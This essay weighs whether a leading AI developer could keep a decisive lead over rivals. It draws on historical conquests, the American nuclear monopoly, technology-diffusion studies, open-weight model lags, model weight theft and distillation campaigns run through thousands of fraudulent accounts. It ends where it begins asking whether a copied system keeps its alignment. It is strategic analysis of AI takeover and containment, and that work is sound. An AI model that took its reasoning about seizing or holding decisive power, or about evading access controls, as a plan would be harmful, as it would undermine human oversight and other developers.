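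The Spanish conquered Mexico and Peru with the help of local allies. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, most of them from peoples who resented Aztec rule. The defenders numbered between 80,000 and 300,000. Spaniards therefore made up at most about 1% of the attacking army, and the two sides may have been about equal in size. Pizarro reached Peru during a civil war and later allied with some of the Inca generals. Kokotajlo describes these alliances himself and credits them to the conquistadors' diplomatic skill, which he thinks came from experience the local rulers lacked. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the cases precedents for a small group gathering a large coalition and ending up in charge of it, rather than for a small army beating a large opponent.

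The role of disease is more contentious. Smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits it as much as Spanish arms and strategy for the city's fall. The Inca empire was also suffering from an epidemic. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had ruled through the emperor and been driven out, that it also struck Cortés's native allies, and that a huge army still defended the city at the end. He adds that disease played no part in Afonso's success. The reply has some force, but an epidemic can wreck a government's chain of command even when it gives neither army an advantage in numbers. Kokotajlo accepts that disease mattered more during the centuries of Spanish control after 1521, when it left too few people to resist the settlers.

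Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that he cherry-picked his cases. He argues that three such conquerors from one small part of Europe within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence, and he doesn't think there were many failed attempts. He had not heard of Afonso when he began the essay, but he predicted from the first two cases that there would be a third and went looking for it. That is better than choosing three favourites, but someone looking for another success will probably find one whether failures were rare or common.

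Some failures are easy to find. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. Only four of them are known to have returned to Spanish territory. Afonso himself attacked Aden, the port near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513 but failed to take it, leaving a gap in his plan to control the region's trade.

A few failures don't refute Kokotajlo's main conclusion, because he claims only that such conquests are occasionally possible, and one real case is enough to show that. Choosing cases by their outcome matters for estimating how likely a takeover is. Those who make the incumbency argument should worry more about the successful conquests than about how the cases were chosen, since their argument requires the leader to win nearly every time.

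### Lopsided wars since 1800

A broad list of wars avoids the bias toward famous ones, but it still omits disputes that ended without fighting. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) lists wars since 1800 in which one side was far stronger than the other. Arreguín-Toft's later book of the same title extends the list to 2003 and about 200 conflicts. The stronger side won 71.5% of them.

Strong sides won less often over the period that average covers. They won 88% of these wars between 1800 and 1849, 80% between 1850 and 1899, 65% between 1900 and 1949, and 49% (21 of 43) between 1950 and 1999. With so few wars in each period, chance could move any of these figures by ten points or more, but it is very unlikely to account for a fall from 88% to 49%.

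Arreguín-Toft measures strength by multiplying each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the result for the stronger side because great powers have commitments elsewhere. To qualify, the stronger side must still be at least five times ahead, which means ten times ahead before the halving. Because the measure is a product, a state with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its troops qualifies (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10). A ten-to-one ratio is therefore a smaller advantage than it seems, and it leaves out wealth and technology, which matter a great deal in comparisons with AI.

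Arreguín-Toft also excludes the few wars in which the two sides became much more equal during the fighting. That makes sense for a study of lopsided wars, but it removes cases where a weak side gained powerful allies, which is one of the main ways leaders lose. A war like Cortés's, which began with 500 men and ended with a vast coalition, would have been excluded.

Researchers disagree about why stronger sides lose wars. Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that the weaker side is fighting for survival and the stronger side is not, so a frustrated public or rival politicians eventually force the stronger side to withdraw. Arreguín-Toft objects that this can't explain why stronger sides have won less often over time, because the gap in power was about as large in early wars as in later ones. He attributes defeats mainly to strategy, arguing that a strong army does well against an opponent that meets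 it in open battle but badly when it uses the same methods against guerrillas.

Either way, greater resources have improved a side's chances without guaranteeing victory, and they have helped less in recent wars. Unrecorded surrenders could mean that the stronger side got its way more than 71.5% of the time. But the incumbency argument can't rely on surrenders to make up the difference. A rival surrenders because it sees that it will lose and can gain something by settling, but a careless developer who doesn't realise that its system is dangerous may never think it is in a dispute.

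### The American nuclear monopoly

Lists of wars and famous conquests also omit a country that had an extraordinary advantage and chose not to use it. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For those four years, only the United States had the most destructive weapon ever made, and its leaders knew that their main rival was trying to build one.

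The lead was smaller in practice than it sounds. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. Air and Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* recounts that the bombs were so heavy that only the largest bombers could carry them. By June 1950 the country had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them to Soviet targets, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way flights. So the capability gap was arguably more useful to the Americans then, ten months after their monopoly ended, than during most of the monopoly.

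President Truman expected the atomic bomb to bring great political advantages. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react to Hiroshima, which Stalin took as a move against the Soviet Union. The American nuclear monopoly also did not make Soviet leaders cautious everywhere. In June 1948 they closed the land routes to West Berlin and reopened them only after the Western powers had supplied the city by air for almost a year.

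Several people proposed using the lead while it lasted. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war if the Soviet Union refused international control of atomic energy. The historian Gian Gentile shows that the idea of preventive war became widespread among American military planners, although they were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful national ideal.

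Governments also tried to prevent a race by agreement. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for international control between July 1944 and June 1946. The last two were the American Baruch Plan and the Soviet Gromyko Plan. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would take charge of dangerous atomic work, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Gromyko Plan called for a ban on the weapons first. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk, which is the problem of trust that Fearon describes, and the talks failed.

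The United States never attacked the Soviet Union, partly out of conscience and partly for practical reasons. American planners lacked good information about where Soviet atomic facilities were, and they expected the Soviet army to overrun much of western Europe if war broke out. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor seriously hinder its advance into Europe.

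A defender of the incumbency argument could reply that the United States never tried to enforce its atomic monopoly, so its failure to keep it is weak evidence about what a determined leader could do. This reply has some merit, since a threat might have worked where bombing would not. But the argument also requires a leader who is willing to act. A decent government would probably refuse to kill millions of people or start a war in Europe to contain a rival, and an AI leader that people trusted for its decency would hesitate for the same reasons. An AI leader would be better placed only if it had a gentler way to stop a rival's project, which atomic bombs did not give the United States.

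Spies shortened the American lead in nuclear weapons by less than many people assume. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union still needed four more years, which he takes as evidence that a leading AI project could keep a useful lead even with spies inside it. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project one or two years. On that estimate, the American lead would have lasted five or six years without spying, which removed between a fifth and a third of it. Soviet engineers spent much of those four years finding uranium and building reactors to turn it into plutonium, and they had to do this work even with the stolen designs.

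The Americans also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than two months later, so any official who had relied on that forecast to put off a decision about the monopoly had already run out of time.

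## How fast rivals caught up in the past and how fast they do in AI

The Soviet Union matched the American atomic bomb in four years, sooner than American intelligence had expected. A single case is weak evidence about how long leads last, but economists have measured catch-up times for dozens of older technologies, and several groups now publish similar measurements for AI.

### From steamships to the internet

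In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies between 1820 and 2003. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Old records seldom show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use later grew. In a country that started late, use will still be rising steeply when it has begun to level off in others.

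The lags shortened greatly over the two centuries. Comin's later paper with Martí Mestieri, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), covers 25 technologies. The average lag was about 120 years for steam and motor ships, 50 for the telephone, 15 for personal computers and mobile phones, and seven for the internet. Some of the decline may come from the data, since a technology invented in 1983 cannot show a lag of a century in records that end about 20 years later. But this can't explain much of it, because most countries had the internet by then and the lags began shortening long before computers.

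These averages include many poor countries that were never competing for the lead. Britain, France and the United States all adopted steamships within about ten years of one another, early in the nineteenth century. The 45-year figure is therefore a better guide to how long a technology takes to reach nearly everyone than to how long a leader stays ahead of its closest follower.

### What rival firms learned, and when

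Competition between firms in the same industry is closer to the contest between AI developers. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries how soon their rivals found out about new technology. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the finished version worked within about a year. Because development often took three years or more, rivals had a good chance of hearing about a project before it was half finished.

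New manufacturing processes leaked more slowly than new products. Rivals can buy a product and take it apart, but they have to learn about a process from suppliers, former employees or talk at conferences.

A rival that knows how a product works still needs time and money to copy it. In an earlier study of 48 new products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitators needed about 70% of the time and 65% of the money that the original had taken. Rivals had copied about 60% of the patented products within four years. So a firm's lead could last several years even though its secret typically lasted about one. Mansfield's figures depend on what firms believed about their rivals, and a firm may not notice a leak until a competing product appears.

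### Why some militaries never caught up

Some followers don't catch up at all, even when the technology is no secret. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use it. His four main cases are the modern battle fleet, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing.

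Carriers require a lot of both. Britain completed HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918, and Japan and the United States had carriers by 1922. But only about fifteen navies have ever operated one, several of them with second-hand British ships. The Soviet Union knew about carriers and could afford a large navy, but it relied mainly on submarines and missiles to threaten American carriers. Its first ship able to launch conventional fighter jets entered service around 1990, about 70 years after *Argus*.

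Nuclear weapons are also expensive, but on Horowitz's account they disrupt an existing force less, since a government can add them to the army and air force it already has. The main obstacles are then money and industry. Ten states have built them, from the United States in 1945 to North Korea, which first tested one in 2006. Treaties and pressure from allies also held some countries back. Suicide bombing is the reverse case. It costs very little, yet old organisations with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it, while many newer groups did.

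Horowitz's theory suggests treating AI as several technologies. Training one of the world's best models costs too much for most followers. Running a model someone else trained costs far less and requires almost no reorganisation. Rebuilding a company or an army around AI may be slow even for an organisation that can afford it. A leader might therefore stay ahead in training the best models but lose exclusive access to what those models can do.

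### How far open-weight models trail

Most measurements of catch-up in AI compare open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls. The gap between the two matters for the incumbency argument because developers can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, and careless or malicious users can remove its safeguards.

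Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones using a score that combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. The lag on a given day is the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open model, scored 337 on one such index. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

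A lag of this kind grows by one day every day and drops when someone releases a better open model, so an estimate made only on release days will be shorter than an average over all days. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses release days and finds that the lag fell from a peak of 9.8 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap sometimes closed completely, as in 2024, when Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

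In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months over the first five months of the year. That is slightly longer than the earlier estimate but well within its interval, and the researchers had changed their method, so it's weak evidence that the gap was growing. The definition of catching up matters more. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the average rose from four months to six. Raschka takes scores at face value, so the six-month figure is the fairer comparison with the 93 days.

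The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model from December 2024, was 9.8 months behind on the index that yaroslavvb uses. On a different set of tests, SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* scores it at 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which had come out only seven months earlier.

Open models seem to be further behind in cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap at 6–7 months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the newest closed models had already reached 171 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

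The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests in mid-2026 on GLM-5.2, the previous model in the series. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* rates it level with closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up on its tests. But it warned that two closed models released in April 2026 had made unusually large jumps, which later open models might not match as quickly.

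All these figures measure how long open models took to match earlier closed ones. Nobody can yet measure how long open developers will need to match today's best closed model. If that model depends on something followers can't easily reproduce, the published lag will understate the real one for months.

### Why private tests give longer lags

In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by about four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests whose questions the testers keep secret.

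The most likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests. The test questions can end up in a model's training data, so the model has in effect seen the answers. Even a developer who filters them out may try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on those tests. Every developer has some incentive to do this, but Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open developers do it more aggressively. Closed developers also have more paying business customers, so they have those customers' problems to work on as well.

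The private figures could be too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a model's score can drop if the host sets it up incorrectly. Some closed developers may also have had access to parts of tests that count as private, which would make their models appear to reach a given level earlier than they did.

Even so, private tests are probably a better measure of whether a follower can match the leader, since a dangerous use of AI is unlikely to resemble a published exam question. If the private figures are roughly right, the real lag is about twice the lag measured by public tests, but still less than a year.

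### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Published estimates of the lag between AI companies compare models that outsiders can use, but the leading companies have stronger ones they haven't released. A November Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), draws on more than two dozen sources and describes models at both companies so powerful that many employees no longer believe anyone can safely release them. The report doesn't establish how many months ahead these models are, and people who fear a model may overrate it. But it gives good reason to think the gap between public models understates the lead.

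Suppose the best closed model on sale is four months ahead of the best open one. If the closed developer's internal model is another *m* months ahead of what it sells, and the open developer has something *n* months better than what it has published, the lag between the two developers is

4 + *m* − *n* months.

With *m* = 4 and *n* = 1, the lag is seven months. Both *m* and *n* are usually unknown, but four months is a realistic value for *m*. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. A comparison that counts from the release date would leave out that time.

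Withholding a model may also slow followers down, because they can't train on its answers. But a model that only its developer can use does little to protect anyone else. Anthropic tried a compromise in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. About five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which has similar strengths but weak safeguards.

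Anthropic competes with the makers of GLM-5.3 and has reasons to stress the danger of open models. Epoch AI also scores GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, so it may not have fully caught up. Still, the case is close to what the incumbency argument describes. A leader saw a dangerous capability coming, kept it from most people, and used the time to strengthen defences. This did not stop the follower, and the head start lasted less than half a year.

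### Having a capability and using it

Followers can obtain a technology (diffusion of capability) decades before they put it to work (diffusion of use). Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but the economist Paul David found that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900. Their share reached half roughly two decades later. Factory owners could buy motors long before that, but they gained little until they rebuilt their factories, which had been designed around a single steam engine.

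Comin and Mestieri found the same split between countries. Poor countries have been adopting new technologies sooner and sooner after rich ones, but the gap in how intensively the two groups use them has widened. A country with only a few thousand computers, for example, has adopted the technology but makes little use of it.

AI shows signs of this already. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people still pay for the best closed models even though open ones have improved, because closed models keep gaining valuable new abilities. So the leading AI company might keep most of the customers, and the income that pays for further research, even if open models are only three or four months behind on tests.

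That helps the leader commercially, but it's much less useful for containment, because one group with one copy of a dangerous system may be enough to cause harm. Such a group doesn't have to retrain its staff or persuade a board. Defence does need wide adoption, because a weakness remains until the people who run the affected computers install the repair.

In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. They turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Slow adoption of AI may be a reason for calm about the economy, but it can make an early lead less protective, because defenders who already have a solution may be too slow in getting it to users.

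### Lags compared with the speed of obsolescence

Comin and Hobijn's 45-year lag is 135 times as long as the four-month lag in AI, but AI models also go out of date much faster than steamships did. A follower that catches up in four months has gained little if the leader replaced its model after two. It therefore makes sense to divide the lag by the time until something clearly better appeared. The ratio is below 1 if the follower got the technology while it was still the best available, and above 1 if the leader already had something better.

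Two of the AI figures below use the time closed models take to double the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is how long a skilled person would take. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in task length, and that the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. For cyber tasks, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives 5.7 months for both the lag and the doubling time.

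| Technology | Follower's lag | Time until something better | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph, average country | 45 years | 41 years (telephone) | 1.1 |
| Bessemer and open-hearth steel, average country | 64 years | 95 years (basic oxygen process) | 0.7 |
| Atomic bomb, Soviet Union | 4.1 years | 7.3 years (hydrogen bomb) | 0.6 |
| Open AI models, general ability | 4 months | 8.5 months (GPT-5 to GPT-5.5) | 0.5 |
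| Open AI models, task length | 4.4 months | 5.5 months (one doubling) | 0.8 |
| Open AI models, cyber tasks | 5.7 months | 5.7 months (one doubling) | 1.0 |

On this measure, AI diffusion is not unusually fast. The AI ratios run from 0.5 to 1.0 and the older ones from 0.6 to 1.1, but the figures are too rough for that difference to be meaningful. Relative to the technology's useful life, open developers catch up with a closed model about as quickly as the Soviet Union caught up with the American fission bomb.

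The result depends on what counts as "something better". The telephone did not make the telegraph useless. Western Union sent its last telegram in 2006, and if that date is the end point, the ratio for the telegraph would be about a quarter. A much stricter definition would call a model out of date as soon as another takes first place. In Epoch AI's data, a new model took first place at least six times between 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026, or about every 43 days. A four-month lag is 2.8 times as long as that, which would make AI diffusion look slow. But several of the new leaders were ahead by less than a point, which is well within the error of the scores, so this version deserves little weight.

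Choosing a different follower changes the ratio at least as much. Japan and the United States had carriers four years after Britain, and jets and angled flight decks made the early designs obsolete after about 34 years, which gives a ratio of 0.1. With the Soviet Union as the follower, the ratio would be 2.1. The closest followers in AI are other closed developers, which are much nearer than the open ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index about six weeks after Fable's release. Divided by the same 8.5 months, that gives a ratio of about 0.2. A leading AI company's lead is therefore roughly as short as Britain's carrier lead over Japan and the United States, relative to how long the technology stays current.

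The ratio is the right measure for a race between developers because it shows whether the follower catches up while the prize is still worth having. But for defenders, calendar time matters. If a hospital needs a year to replace vulnerable software, a five-month head start is too short, however many generations of AI pass in that time.

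## What can be copied from a leading AI system

How long a head start lasts depends partly on how much of the leader's work a follower has to repeat. A navy with the plans for a battleship still had to build it, but an AI developer can in principle take a rival's finished model, because it is a computer file. The file is only part of what puts an AI company ahead, though, and the other parts reach rivals in other ways.

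| Part of the lead | How a follower gets it | What the follower must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Publication or theft | Chips to run the model |
| Model outputs | Paid or disguised access | A model of its own and chips to train it |
| Training methods | Papers, leaks, former employees | Experiments to make them work |
| Staff know-how | Hiring | A whole team and time to work together |
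| Training data | Public sources, purchase, theft | Selection and cleaning |
| Chips and electricity | Purchase, rental, construction | Money and often years |
| Customers | Competition | A better or cheaper product |

A file can be transferred in an afternoon, but a power station takes years to build even with the drawings. Most of what made past leaders strong was also slow to build, even for a rival who had the plans. An army consisted of people who had trained together, officers who knew them and suppliers who kept them fed and armed, so capturing the enemy's drill manual did not give a general an equivalent army. Factories also depended on skilled workers and on the firms that sold them parts.

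### Britain's export bans

For more than a century, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by law. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists the statutes. The first, in 1695, covered textile equipment, and later ones also covered the recruitment of skilled workers for jobs abroad. A 1786 act added equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather, and a 1799 act covered coal miners.

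British officials could sometimes stop a machine from leaving the country, but people were much harder to stop. In 1787 an American named Tench Coxe sent an agent to Britain for models of Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame. *Britain and America Battle for Technological Prowess in the Eighteenth Century* recounts that customs officials seized the models and the agent had to pay a fine. Two years later Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, posed as a farmer and sailed for New York. According to City Journal, he completed the first working water-powered cotton-spinning mill in the United States in about a year. Written plans alone would probably not have been enough. English inventors had patented cotton-spinning machinery in the 1730s, but both mills that tried to use those patents in the 1740s failed.

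In 1824 a parliamentary committee concluded that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop determined artisans from leaving the country, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Parliament lifted the ban on their emigration that year but restricted machinery exports until 1843. A machine-maker could now legally move to France and build machines there that he could not freely export from England. In an 1826 debate, also in Hansard, one member complained that skilled machine-makers were emigrating daily to do this.

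The bans failed, but Britain remained the leading industrial economy for decades, and most countries that could have copied its machines did not. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2024) offer one reason in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*. They argue that Japan could absorb industrial technology in the late nineteenth century only after its government had put vast amounts of technical knowledge into writing. Few other non-Western countries had similar texts. On this account, machines and migrants helped only where people could learn the rest of what they needed to know. AI developers are in a much better position than most of Britain's followers were, since they can read many of the field's basic methods in published papers and download working code.

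### What imitation costs

Followers that can copy a leader still have to spend money and time doing it. In the 1981 study of 48 new products by Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, imitation took about two-thirds as much money and time as developing the original. According to Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, those figures cover everything an imitator needed to bring out a rival product, from research and a pilot plant to manufacturing equipment and the start of marketing. The time is counted from when the imitator began its own research, so if the original took three years, a typical imitator would have needed about two.

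Patents added little to the cost of imitation for most products. The firms estimated an increase of less than 20% for 23 of 33 products, although the effect was larger for drugs. Mansfield also found that industries whose products were cheap to imitate tended to have many competing firms instead of a few dominant ones. If that holds for AI, cheap copying would make it harder for one company to stay far ahead.

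However, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons are much harder to copy than they were a century ago because they have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each new component can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of components. In a modern jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter.

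Before the First World War, an industrial country could overcome such problems mainly by raising money and building shipyards. Germany soon matched Britain's new battleship, the *Dreadnought*. Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-made warships in 1905, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships faster and larger than their British counterparts. China found it harder to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, even though it had access to global suppliers and used cyber espionage on a huge scale.

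Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference largely to tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words. In an article for War on the Rocks, they quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

Two cases a century apart can't prove a general trend, and Germany in 1906 differed from modern China in many ways besides the complexity of the weapon it was trying to match. The argument also sets a high standard for success, which is matching the best weapon in the world. China put its own stealth fighter, the J-20, into service in 2017, about 12 years after the F-22. Although a follower may lose an air war if its fighter is slightly worse, it could still cause a catastrophe with a slightly worse AI system.

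### Stealing a model

A large AI model has far more parts than any aircraft, yet a computer can copy it without error. Its parts are weights, which are numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. There may be a trillion of them, which at one byte each take up one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Gilli and Gilli's argument implies that something this complicated should be almost impossible to imitate, but an AI model consists entirely of data that a thief could copy perfectly. In the F-35, a newer American fighter, the only part a thief could copy perfectly is the software, which has 5.6 million lines.

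A company that steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the costs that Mansfield counted. It does no research or training, and needs only ordinary software and enough chips to run the model. Soviet engineers with a stolen bomb design still had to find uranium and build reactors, but anyone with money can rent chips by the hour, unless export controls or the chip owner's checks prevent it.

Stealing a model does not give the thief the ability to make the next one. That requires knowing how to choose and mix training data, how to keep thousands of chips working together for months, and which promising ideas fail at large scale. Staff learn much of this from failed experiments that nobody writes up. A lack of similar tacit knowledge slowed China's work on stealth fighters, and the complexity argument applies quite well here. A follower that steals a model could therefore catch up for one generation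 and fall behind again when the leader releases a successor.

Unlike a stolen aircraft, a sufficiently capable stolen model could explain training methods to the thief, write the code and run experiments. If AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, a thief that lacks know-how may be able to get some of it from the model.

### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, and it requires no break-in. The teacher answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and the developer trains the student to produce similar answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The technique is legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models.

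Producing a good answer is expensive, but reusing it costs almost nothing. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review covers a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and made 10,750 training examples for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They could then reuse those examples without querying o1 again.

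Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes much larger operations by three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together they had over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax had more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. The laboratories concentrated on some of Claude's strongest skills, such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which lets a developer train its own model by rewarding good answers as well as by imitation.

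The account is good evidence that followers want what the leader has and can collect it on a large scale. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, who replaced blocked accounts with new ones. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A British customs officer could search a ship, but an AI company has to pick out suspicious customers from ordinary ones who may be asking similar questions, and the accounts in these campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each.

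But Anthropic did not measure how much training on Claude's answers improved the three laboratories' models. It says their advances depended "in significant part" on American models, but it does not compare a model trained on Claude's answers with an otherwise identical one trained without them, or establish how many of the 16 million exchanges were used in training. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to the improvement, since DeepSeek's 150,000 are few compared with MiniMax's total but 30 times the number of answers in the Shanghai project. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to emphasise how much they relied on copying.

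American officials have gone further than Anthropic. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that three US agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' development. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

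GLM-5.3's history gives the Chinese side some support. Its developer, Z.AI, is among the six companies in the advisory, which lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus as the models they targeted. Yet on cyber tasks GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to trusted defenders. If the advisory's list is complete, Z.AI did this without training on Mythos Preview's answers, so restricting access to a leader's best model may not keep followers far behind.

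Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the student model's developer still needs chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on distillation too heavily will depend on other people's breakthroughs. A follower that only imitates will tend to stay behind, though one that starts from the leader's answers and then does its own training could overtake the leader.

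The leader can respond by making its answers less useful. The American agencies suggest that companies subtly alter what they send to suspected distillers without telling them. An honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A leader could protect itself better by selling nothing, but customers pay for the research that keeps it ahead.

### Many copies of one system

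Easy copying also helps the leader, because it can run as many copies of its best system as its chips allow. Earlier leaders couldn't copy their best people. When Cortés marched out of Tenochtitlán to meet the Spanish force that had come to arrest him, he had to leave the city to a deputy, Pedro de Alvarado. Alvarado's men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against the Spanish. A copy of Cortés might have made other mistakes, but he wouldn't have made this one through ignorance of Cortés's plans.

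Companies have the same difficulty when they try to grow. A firm with one brilliant engineer can't hire a thousand more like her, and it may spend years training people who then leave. But an AI developer can start another copy of its best system, with all the same skills, in about the time it takes to load the file.

The value of a stolen model depends mostly on chips. If copies of a system can work independently, a developer's total output is the useful work one copy does in a day multiplied by the number of copies the developer can run. A leader whose system does twice as much work per copy, and who can run five times as many copies, does ten times as much work as the follower. If the follower steals the leader's model, and each copy needs as many chips as a copy of the follower's old system did, the leader's advantage falls to five times, all of it from having more chips.

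Theft can put a follower with more chips ahead of the leader. Suppose the leader's system is again twice as productive, but the follower can run twice as many copies, so the two start level. After stealing the system, the follower does twice as much work as the leader. A small laboratory that has an excellent model and is competing with a rich government therefore has more to lose from theft than a company that owns much of the world's computing hardware.

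Multiplying by the number of copies overstates the benefit of running them, because some work has to be done in order and copies of one system share its weaknesses. A few of ten thousand employees will probably notice that a plan is foolish, but ten thousand copies of one AI system may all miss the same problem. A trick that fools one copy may also fool the rest.

### Whether alignment comes with the copy

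Copying could upset the order of events that the incumbency argument relies on, because the dangerous latecomer might be a copy of the leader's own system whose aims someone else has changed. Much depends on whether a follower that copies the leader's capability also gets its alignment.

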